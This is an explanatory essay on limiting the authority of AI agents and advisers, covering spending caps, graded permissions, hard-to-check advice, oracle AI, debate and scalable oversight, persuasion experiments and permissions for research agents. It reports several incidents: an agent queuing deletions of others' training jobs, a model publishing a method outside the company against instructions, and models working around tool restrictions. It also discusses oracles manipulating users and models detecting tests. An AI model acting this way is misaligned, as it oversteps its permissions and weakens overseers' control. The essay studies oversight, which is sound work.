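Nobody can reverse a disclosure, because people who have read or copied a document still have the information. The owner can sometimes make the secret useless, for example by changing a leaked password, but a patient can't change a medical history. Physical harm is also often permanent, and restoring a plant's control software from a snapshot doesn't heal people injured in an explosion.

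Banks can sometimes recover transferred money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers, and in the cases it pursued, banks froze 71% of the money at stake in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Owners probably get back a smaller share of all wrongly sent money, because victims reported these cases promptly and frozen money is not always refunded. Transfers can't reliably be reversed if banks fail to freeze about a third of the money even in these favourable cases.

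Delaying settlement would recover more, because the money would not yet have left. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 additional hours. How much a delay helps depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. If people take one day on average to notice a mistake, and are equally likely to notice any remaining mistake at any moment, a one-day hold would catch 63% of mistakes and a three-day hold 95%. Many business payments can wait three days, but the delay could remove the benefit of letting a shopping agent pay when it is trying to get an overnight price.

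### What a cap limits

A cap limits the loss from irreversible actions by limiting how many of them an agent can take. The largest possible loss in a day is

cap per agent × number of agents

An agent with a cap of $100 a day can lose at most $100 a day, but a company running 10,000 copies under the same cap could lose $1 million a day. The likelihood of that loss depends on whether the copies fail independently or together. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of wasting its whole cap on any given day, independent failures would lose about $1,000 a day on average, while copies that always fail together would lose $1 million about once every 1,000 days.

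| | Copies fail separately | Copies share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss on a typical day | About $1,000 | Nothing |
| Worst day in 1,000 | About $2,100 | $1 million |

The average loss is the same, but a company whose agents share a flaw would see no losses for years and might conclude that its cap was stricter than necessary. Copies of one model are likely to share flaws because they have the same training and respond to the same misleading input in similar ways.

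The company could also cap total spending. If each of the 10,000 copies normally spends $3 a day, a combined limit of $50,000 would leave normal spending unaffected and make the worst possible day cost 20 times less. Knight Capital lacked an effective limit of this kind in 2012, when faulty software cost it more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm had not linked an account to its firm-wide capital limits. Companies can also introduce a new version gradually. If only 100 copies receive it on the first day, a flaw could cost at most $10,000 before anyone saw it.

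A total cap is harder to apply when the copies belong to 10,000 customers. Each customer sees only a possible loss of $100, and only the agent's developer or a payment network could add up the losses. The daily limit also resets every morning, so a flaw that went unnoticed for 30 days could cost each customer $3,000, or $30 million in total. A fixed budget for a whole task, like the one in Mastercard's system for payments between machines, avoids the daily reset.

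Spending caps do not limit harm that costs almost nothing to cause. An agent can email a customer list to a stranger, delete a database or send a false warning to thousands of people for less than a cent. Companies can also cap other quantities, such as messages sent, records read or machines stopped. A limit of 20 pods an hour would have confined the attempted shutdown at Anthropic to 1% of its targets in the first hour. These caps work when harm builds up gradually, but they do little when a single action does all the damage, such as disclosing one password or sending one bad command to a chemical plant. In those cases, the only useful limit is to withhold the permission.

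### Granting authority as evidence accumulates

In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a policy paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Saadé (2026) recommend that people be able to change or withdraw an agent's permissions in response to its behaviour, its surroundings and signs of risk.

Arora and colleagues turn this into a written policy that a team completes before building an agent. The policy sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may propose for a person's approval, and those it may never take. In their hospital example, an agent that helps prepare patients for discharge may read charts, compare medication lists and draft discharge instructions for a clinician. It may not sign a discharge order or send the instructions to the patient, and it must stop if missing data remains unresolved for two hours.

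The team also has to justify using an agent at all, with a target set in advance. This tests whether letting a system act adds enough value over having it advise. The hospital agent would have to reduce discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients. Under this method, an agent isn't justified for routine code review, because a simpler system that drafts comments would do the job. Arora and colleagues developed the policy with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tried it in a working hospital.

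Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, ties an agent's budget to tests of whether it understands its limits. The tests measure how well it keeps to its instructions, whether it resists invented information, and how it responds to ethical dilemmas under pressure. Each score corresponds to a level, and the agent gets the lowest of the three:

level = min(level for instructions, level for resisting invention, level for ethical dilemmas)

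Each level caps the total penalties an agent could owe for breaking its contracts. An agent that is excellent at two tests and poor at the third gets the budget of a poor agent. The certified scores also decay over time. If they halve every 90 days, an agent that scored 0.9 and needs 0.6 for its level would have to retake the tests after about 53 days. Helper agents must qualify separately, and a chain of agents gets the level of its weakest member, so an agent cannot pass its permissions to an unqualified one.

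Baxi proves that no agent's exposure can exceed its ceiling, but this follows fairly directly because the system refuses contracts that would take an agent above it. The ceiling counts only penalties written into contracts, so it leaves out harm to outsiders unless a contract includes a penalty for it. Ten thousand copies of one model would also get nearly the same scores and pass together, each with its own ceiling. The plan covers only work that software can check, which excludes open-ended research, and it depends on Baxi's own tests predicting behaviour in real markets. Tomašev and colleagues cite findings that some models can detect a test and change their behaviour during it, so a good score might not show how an agent behaves outside the test.

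Records of real work avoid that problem, but they grow slowly. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If Utah's 250 reviewed prescription renewals for each class of medicines were all correct, they could show with the same confidence that the error rate was below about 1.2%. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 correct renewals in a row.

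A company can collect that many results for refunds or invoices within weeks and absorb the losses from mistakes. It cannot do so for commands to a chemical plant, where one failure during the trial would be the disaster the limits exist to prevent. Evidence from reversible actions may help, but it comes from situations where the agent had less power to do harm.

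## Advice that humans cannot check

Permissions, caps and undo functions limit what a system can do, but they do not limit de facto authority, the power an adviser has when people follow its advice without an effective check. A simple way to measure the danger is the share of all recommendations that are wrong and that people carry out anyway:

e × (1 − c)

If an adviser's error rate is e and people catch a share c of its errors, then e(1 − c) of its recommendations are mistakes that take effect. An adviser that is wrong 10% of the time, with 90% of its errors caught, has a rate of 1%. Suppose a better version is wrong only 1% of the time, but people trust it so much that they catch just 5% of its errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands late in a session. Then 0.95% of its recommendations are mistakes that take effect. The better version makes a tenth as many errors, but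 the people who follow it are hardly any safer. The factor 1 − c measures how much authority the adviser has, from 0 when people catch every error to 1 when they catch none.

The measure counts every error equally, so researchers need to calculate it separately for small mistakes and disasters. It also assumes that errors are accidental. A system that misled people on purpose would choose the errors they were least likely to notice, so a value of c measured on accidental errors would be too high. Researchers can calculate e and c only if somebody eventually finds out which recommendations were wrong.

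An adviser can also gain influence even when every user is free to ignore it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a safe tool, changes traffic because so many drivers follow its routes. A driver can judge whether a suggested street looks sensible, but cannot see what happens when thousands of others receive the same suggestion.

### Three ways to check advice

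How much an adviser's errors matter depends on when people can discover them.

| When people can check | Examples | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A password for a locked file; a proof that a computer can verify | Whether the user asked the right question |
| After a small trial | A new setting for a cooling plant; a change to a website | Harm that is rare, slow or appears only at full scale |
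| Only after the full consequences | A merger; a military strategy; a design for a more powerful AI | Almost everything, until it is too late to choose differently |

A small trial works well when the results show quickly, as they did with Google's cooling advice. But a small trial, like the doctors' first 250 reviews in Utah's prescription pilot, will usually miss rare mistakes. A small trial also cannot test advice whose effect depends on everyone adopting it, such as a new rule for a whole financial market.

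Better tools can make advice easier to check. Engineers can test a cooling plan in a digital twin before using it on the real plant, though they then have to trust the simulation. The checker's skill matters too, since a specialist may immediately spot a wrong diagnosis that the patient could discover only by getting worse.

### Why the most powerful advice may be uncheckable

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. Its answers affect the world through the people who read them, and a system much more intelligent than its users might learn to exploit their weaknesses.

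Bostrom developed these worries in *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises them, an oracle trained to answer correctly might steer its users towards easy questions, or towards making the world easier to predict. For example, if a shop scored an oracle on its sales forecasts, the oracle might recommend long fixed-price contracts because they make sales predictable, even if the shop would earn more without them. The shop could check every forecast and find it accurate without noticing the problem.

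Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI adviser might recommend giving itself more power without having any desire for it. A good plan makes the best use of the user's resources, and the most powerful of these may be the AI itself. The best plan for almost any goal could therefore be to turn the adviser into an agent that pursues the goal directly. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated proposal with this side effect, or could lead people to consult the adviser often and always follow its advice.

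Suppose a company asks an AI adviser how to double its profits in five years. The adviser proposes automated purchasing, a live feed of sales data and a weekly price review based on the adviser's own forecasts. Each step seems reasonable. Two years later, nobody at the company can set prices without the adviser, although no manager decided to give it that control.

Readers of the post objected that a tool with a limited task would not behave this way, just as Google Maps does not answer a question about one town with a route to another. A supporter of the argument replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does, not what the plan contains. He could construct a toy case in which the tool's best plan was to become an agent, but accepted that learning how well it applied to real systems would take much longer. A user could forbid plans that give the AI more power, but would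 then have to recognise plans that do so indirectly.

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that remove the incentive to manipulate. In the first, people randomly choose some answers to leave unread and score the oracle only on those. The oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, because its score never depends on an answer anyone has seen. This works for questions such as tomorrow's share price, where events later reveal the correct answer. It does not work for "how should we reorganise the company?", because people cannot score a plan without trying it.

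The second design limits how much the oracle can communicate, for example by letting it choose only from a short list of answers written by people, who can examine them all in advance. But the list leaves out any plan its writers did not think of, and such plans are a large part of what a very capable adviser could offer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky criticised, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that no AI output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world after they have checked it. He had in mind what he calls a pivotal act, one large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He reasoned that people would need a powerful AI for such an act only because it knew things about the world that they did not, so they could not work out everything its plan would do. He added that the plan's effects would play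 out across a complicated world before anyone could tell whether they were good.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people need a single decisive plan. If they can instead use thousands of smaller contributions, they might be able to check each one, even though no one could check the combined effect in advance.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, replied within days in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how much easier it is to evaluate good work than to produce it, particularly in research and development. A scientist can often recognise a correct explanation that they could not have found themselves. Christiano also expected early powerful AI to learn from smaller tasks with quick feedback and to contribute to large projects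 made up of such tasks, so people would not have to judge one huge plan from an unfamiliar mind.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed this using the example of portable air conditioners. Models with a single hose blow indoor air out of the building, which draws warm air in through cracks. Models with two hoses avoid this, but many customers buy the single-hose kind and review it highly. They believe they have checked it because they feel cold air coming out, but they do not notice the warm air elsewhere. Christiano thought Wentworth had overstated the loss of efficiency. Although both understood the physics, they needed an experiment to argue the point, and Wentworth ran one at home.

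Wentworth generalised the point in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation in General* (2022), arguing that checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but mathematicians have proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The belief that checking is easier comes partly from puzzles such as Sudoku, where a finished grid takes a minute to check.

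Christiano and Wentworth are partly discussing different checks. A customer can easily test whether accounting software adds up invoices correctly. Checking that it does nothing else, such as sending copies to a stranger on some future date, may take longer than writing the software did. Most evaluation in research is of the first kind, which supports Christiano. But the safety of advice from an untrustworthy system also depends on the second kind, where Wentworth's examples are stronger.

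Christiano also relies on people having assistance, and he helped develop methods, including debate, in which AI systems help with checking. Whether these methods settle the dispute depends on whether people can break a large piece of advice into parts they can check, and whether correct parts guarantee a good whole. Demirer and colleagues make a similar assumption when a person checks only the last step in their chains of tasks. A merger could have correct accounts, a sound legal contract and accurate sales forecasts for each firm, and still fail because the two workforces cannot cooperate.

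### Mathematics with machine-checked proofs

Mathematics is the best case for checking, because a complete proof is either valid or not and nobody has to wait for its consequences to judge it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results on open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

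Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A mathematician who trusts Lean does not have to follow the proof, only to confirm that the statement Lean checked means what it should. One 199-page manuscript concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, and proves that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick. Someone else has also rerun the check. In such a case, c is close to 1 for errors of logic, no matter how much more capable the model is than its readers.

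Lean proofs cover only about 42% of the main results, or roughly 156 of the 372 groups, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to read the rest. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in two others that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more. The company says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

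Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, so the error rate is at least that high and could be higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An undetected error does more damage when other results build on it. Leech and colleagues note that the model's answer to a famous question about equations with fractional solutions depends on two other new and unconfirmed results from the same release.

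A producer's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute for checking it. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, but that one OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

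Lean also does not check that a formal proof matches the text that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives the wrong value at x = 0. The model produced a valid proof using the correct factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily have concluded that the original argument was right.

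They found the same problem in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the written paper controls a quantity using four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a mathematician who built on the lemma as the paper states it would be relying on something Lean had not checked.

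Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can translate every ordinary mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than deciding whether a program will stop. An expert may still be able to check a particular nine-line statement, but a book-length text with hundreds of definitions is harder to check because somebody has to compare each definition with its translation. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

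People may also be unable to judge the importance of a valid proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of them formally verified. Novelty needs a separate check. Scientific American reports that experts traced the key step in an earlier result from Astra to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's announcement had not mentioned.

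In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, the existence of the theory behind much of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Waiting does no harm here, so the committee can take months to check the proof, but a company would not have months to check advice of similar length about a competitor's move next week.

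### What happens when people check AI advice

Most professional advice cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof, and experiments show that people are poor at deciding when to overrule an AI. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, and better on tasks that involved creating something.

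Those experiments mostly used older systems, but a simple calculation explains why the pattern could persist. Let f be the share of correct recommendations that people wrongly reject. Overruling the adviser improves the results only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but also rejects 5% of its correct answers. The reviewer fixes 5% of cases and spoils 4.5%, a net gain of 0.5 percentage points. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer fixes 0.5% of cases and spoils almost 5%. To raise accuracy, the reviewer would then have to reject fewer than about one correct answer in 200. A reviewer who prevents rare disasters can still be worth the cost, but a firm that looks only at average accuracy would have a reason to remove the check.

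In later medical trials, access to GPT-4 made little difference to doctors' scores in one case and helped in another. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors could have scored much higher by accepting more of its advice. In a 2025 trial of 92 doctors deciding how to treat patients, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points, and the model alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.

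*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured how far doctors follow bad advice. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received sound recommendations. For the other group, the researchers deliberately inserted a serious error into three of the six. Average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

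If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 points, so the doctors missed roughly a quarter of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. They still caught many errors, but doctors in a busy clinic might catch fewer, because these cases were written summaries that included all the necessary information, and no patients were waiting.

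X-ray images seem harder to read independently. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was right, about 80% of the radiologists' ratings were right, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time and very experienced ones 45%. Even if every correct rating counts as a caught error, the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

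Experience therefore raises c, which is a reason to worry about advisers that do the work that would otherwise give people experience. If a hospital let AI handle the routine scans, in ten years it might have fewer doctors able to overrule the AI.

### Persuasion

The way an adviser argues also affects how carefully people examine its advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a persuader. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political conversation, and how much further AI moved it.

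| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the last row, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI on average.

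The AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made.

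Checking all 37 claims at two minutes each would take 74 minutes, after a conversation that typically lasted 14. Someone deciding whether to approve an AI's proposal faces the same problem, and will probably check a few claims and judge the rest by how convincing they sound. Limiting the length of the AI's case would help, much like the limits on Armstrong and O'Rorke's restricted oracle, but the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

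The participants were members of the public discussing political questions, which often have no correct answer, so the results do not show how easily an AI could talk an engineer into an unsafe design. The AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading matters less for approvals, because people usually approve a proposal soon after reading the argument for it.

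In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. So the effect extended to donations of real money, though only small amounts.

### Debate between AI systems

If one persuasive adviser can mislead a judge, a second might expose the deception. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each trying to convince a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. The judge does not have to understand the whole question, because each system can point to the step where the other's argument fails.

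In early experiments, the judge had to answer a question about a story they could not read, while the debaters could read and quote it.

| Study | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People | 88% | 60% with no help |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Weaker AI models | 76% | 48% with no help |

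In the 2023 experiment, people played the advisers and debaters, and the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. In debate, the opponent could quote the missing passage. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. Hackenburg's results suggest that a more persuasive single adviser could instead make judges less accurate, since the number of claims convinced people whether or not the claims were true. An opponent who can produce 37 rebuttals as quickly as the adviser produces 37 claims gives the judge some protection, but the judge then has 74 claims to consider.

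In those tests, the story determined the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than having the judge answer alone mainly when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, with mixed results on other tasks. A debate about a merger could reveal a false figure in the accounts, but neither side could quote a text that shows how the merger will turn out.

The advantage shrinks as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how often a weaker system successfully oversees a stronger one in four games. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in an ordinary contest means the stronger side wins about ten games in eleven, oversight succeeded 52% of the time with debate and at most 14% in the other three games, which included finding hidden flaws in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that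 all the success rates fell as the overseen system became stronger.

That paper tests debate as a source of training signals, with a weak judge rewarding a stronger model after hearing both sides, and finds that debate helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) sets a harder test by giving about half the judges a correct belief at the start and the other half a false one. This separates what the debate taught the judges from what they already knew. People corrected themselves, but weaker AI judges did not. Firms will want AI judges because human judges are slow, but this result suggests that an AI judge may keep the assumption it began with.

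Debate also gives no protection against a blind spot that both systems share, which is likely if they are copies of one model.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes removing the adviser's motive to mislead rather than trying to detect misleading advice. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a system that has no goals in the world and is designed only to explain and predict. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both parts track their uncertainty, so the system does not have to commit confidently to one theory.

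The training is also supposed to teach the model to distinguish facts from what people say about them. A chatbot that learns to continue human text also learns to reproduce the motives behind it, including the desire to flatter or deceive. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether the sentence is true.

Bengio and his colleagues expect people to use such a system for research and as a guardrail on ordinary agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives cautious upper bounds on the probability of harm by giving weight to pessimistic theories that the evidence has not ruled out,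 and tests these bounds in a small simulated game.

This kind of caution can change the decision. Suppose the system gives 90% probability to a theory under which the risk of an action is 0.1%, and 10% to a theory under which it is 30%. The average risk is about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit on average risk would allow the action. A guardrail that applied the same limit to the highest risk under any theory still considered plausible would block it, but it would also block many harmless actions, as the strict permission systems did.

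One objection is that a predictor, like Karnofsky's tool, becomes an agent as soon as a program carries out its answers. Bengio and his colleagues recognise this, and their design therefore still needs rules about who may use the system and for what. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a related warning about the predictor itself, noting that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents well although it was trained only to predict text.

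Predictions can also change what they predict. If a bank's customers read that it will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system trained to be accurate could then be rewarded for alarming forecasts, unless its training ignored the effects of its answers, as in Armstrong and O'Rorke's design, which scores only answers that no one reads.

People would also have to trust the probabilities. If a forecaster gives thousands of actions a 1% risk, they can check whether about one in a hundred goes wrong. They cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, where the guardrail would matter most. In the measure of de facto authority, c might then be close to 0 for the Scientist AI's own errors, and safety would depend on e being very small.

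Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025, with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop the idea. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it offers no working system to compare with the best agents. If the plan succeeded, people could let the guardrail veto actions but not start them. A mistaken veto usually does less harm than a mistaken action, although stopping a power station or a medical device can also be harmful.

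## AI research: the need for compute and training code

Designs for more powerful AI are among the hardest kinds of advice to check, and AI companies already use their own systems to help produce them. Most of this happens through internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, often before public release. An internal research agent may have access to the company's code, computing clusters and models in training. How much of that access it needs depends on what each permission adds to the research.

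### What a research agent could be allowed to do

An agent that works on AI research could hold six permissions, listed here from the least to the most powerful.

| Permission | What it adds | What harm it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | The agent finds bugs, explains unfamiliar code and suggests experiments | Leaked trade secrets, if the agent can also send messages out |
| Write code | Engineers spend less time writing and debugging | Errors or security holes that reviewers miss |
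| Start experiments | The agent tests its own ideas and learns from the results | Wasted computing, or code that reaches systems it should not |
| Allocate compute | Chips move to promising work at any hour | Stopping other teams' work, or running copies of the agent that nobody monitors |
| Change the training of a new model | Improvements go straight into the next model | Passing the agent's flaws to its successor, or weakening its safety training |
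| Release the new model | Customers get it sooner | Spreading any of those flaws to everyone who uses it |

An agent with read-only access to code can only suggest changes. Write permission gives it authority over the changes that nobody reviews before they merge, which made up about a third of all changes at the company He and colleagues studied.

An agent that is allowed to start experiments can learn by acting, which Gwern considers the main advantage of agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that, in one test, a model found a better way to train a small language model, then published the method outside the company although it had been told to report only to staff.

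Compute is scarce, so an agent that allocates it can damage work it can't otherwise access. A Claude agent at Anthropic queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

Changes to training can do harm that takes longer to appear. People already make such changes by mistake. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded its models for working around restrictions on their tools. An agent with permission to change training could add a similar environment, by accident or on purpose, and the company might learn of it only from the finished model's behaviour.

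Permission to release a model is the most dangerous permission, but a laboratory uses it least often, so human approval takes little staff time. If 20 people spent a week reviewing each of six releases a year, the work would equal two to three full-time jobs. Approving changes to training is harder, because training includes thousands of small choices, such as which practice tasks to set and how to score them. People can approve the general method, but if AI agents write the tasks, people will probably look at only a sample.

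### A hundred experiments a day

Suppose an agent can run 100 experiments a day and people have time to approve 10. If each experiment has a 2% chance of finding something useful, the agent working alone makes two useful findings a day on average. How much an approval rule reduces that number depends on what people approve.

| What people approve | Experiments a day | Useful findings a day |
|---|---|---|
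| Nothing | 100 | 2 |
| Ten experiments picked at random | 10 | 0.2 |
| The ten the agent ranks highest, if these are four times as likely to succeed | 10 | 0.8 |
| Ten plans of ten experiments each | 100 | 2 |

Having the agent rank experiments recovers 40% of the findings with a tenth of the computing, but it lets the agent decide which experiments people consider. Having people approve the agent's plans recovers all the findings. Each plan could have a fixed budget of chips and run in an isolated cluster, and the agent could change later experiments in response to earlier ones. The agent would then have authority within the plan, and the last decision people made would be the budget.

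The laboratory could also hire more reviewers. If each approval takes half an hour of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, it costs $75, which is 7.5 times the cost of an experiment that uses $10 of computing but less than 1% of the cost of one that uses $10,000. The laboratory therefore has a strong economic reason to stop requiring approval for small experiments and hardly any to stop requiring it for large ones, which are usually the ones that matter for safety. It may also lack the chips to run all 100 experiments. If it has enough for only 20, approving 10 halves the number it runs instead of cutting it by nine-tenths.

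Besides taking up the reviewer's time, review can delay research when each experiment depends on the last. An agent that runs 100 experiments a day, one after another, needs about 14 minutes for each, so ten take 2.4 hours. If a person takes two hours to answer each request, the same ten take more than 22 hours.

Requiring approval also reduces risk by limiting how many experiments an agent runs. If one experiment in 1,000 does something harmful, an agent running 100 a day causes harm about every ten days. An agent running ten a day causes harm about every 100 days, even if the reviewers catch nothing. If reviewers instead approved ten plans covering all 100 experiments, that protection would be lost, and the isolated cluster would have to make up for it.

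### What the laboratories report about automation

The companies' own figures suggest that agents already hold the lower permissions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, and it used its own models to make the ratings.

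The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of research speed, since Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. The 26% figure is more relevant. If it measured time, and Claude did that share of the work instantly, Anthropic's research would be at most 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. In the RAND model, growth increased little when the share of AI researchers was below a similar level, though the model covered a whole country's research workforce. But the 26% figure rose from almost nothing in six months, and the possible speedup would climb steeply if it kept growing.

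OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

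Outside researchers have found a gap between doing the engineering and doing good research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge work on their own questions harshly. Still, the agents could already write the code and run the experiments, so permission to do more would probably not have made their papers good enough.

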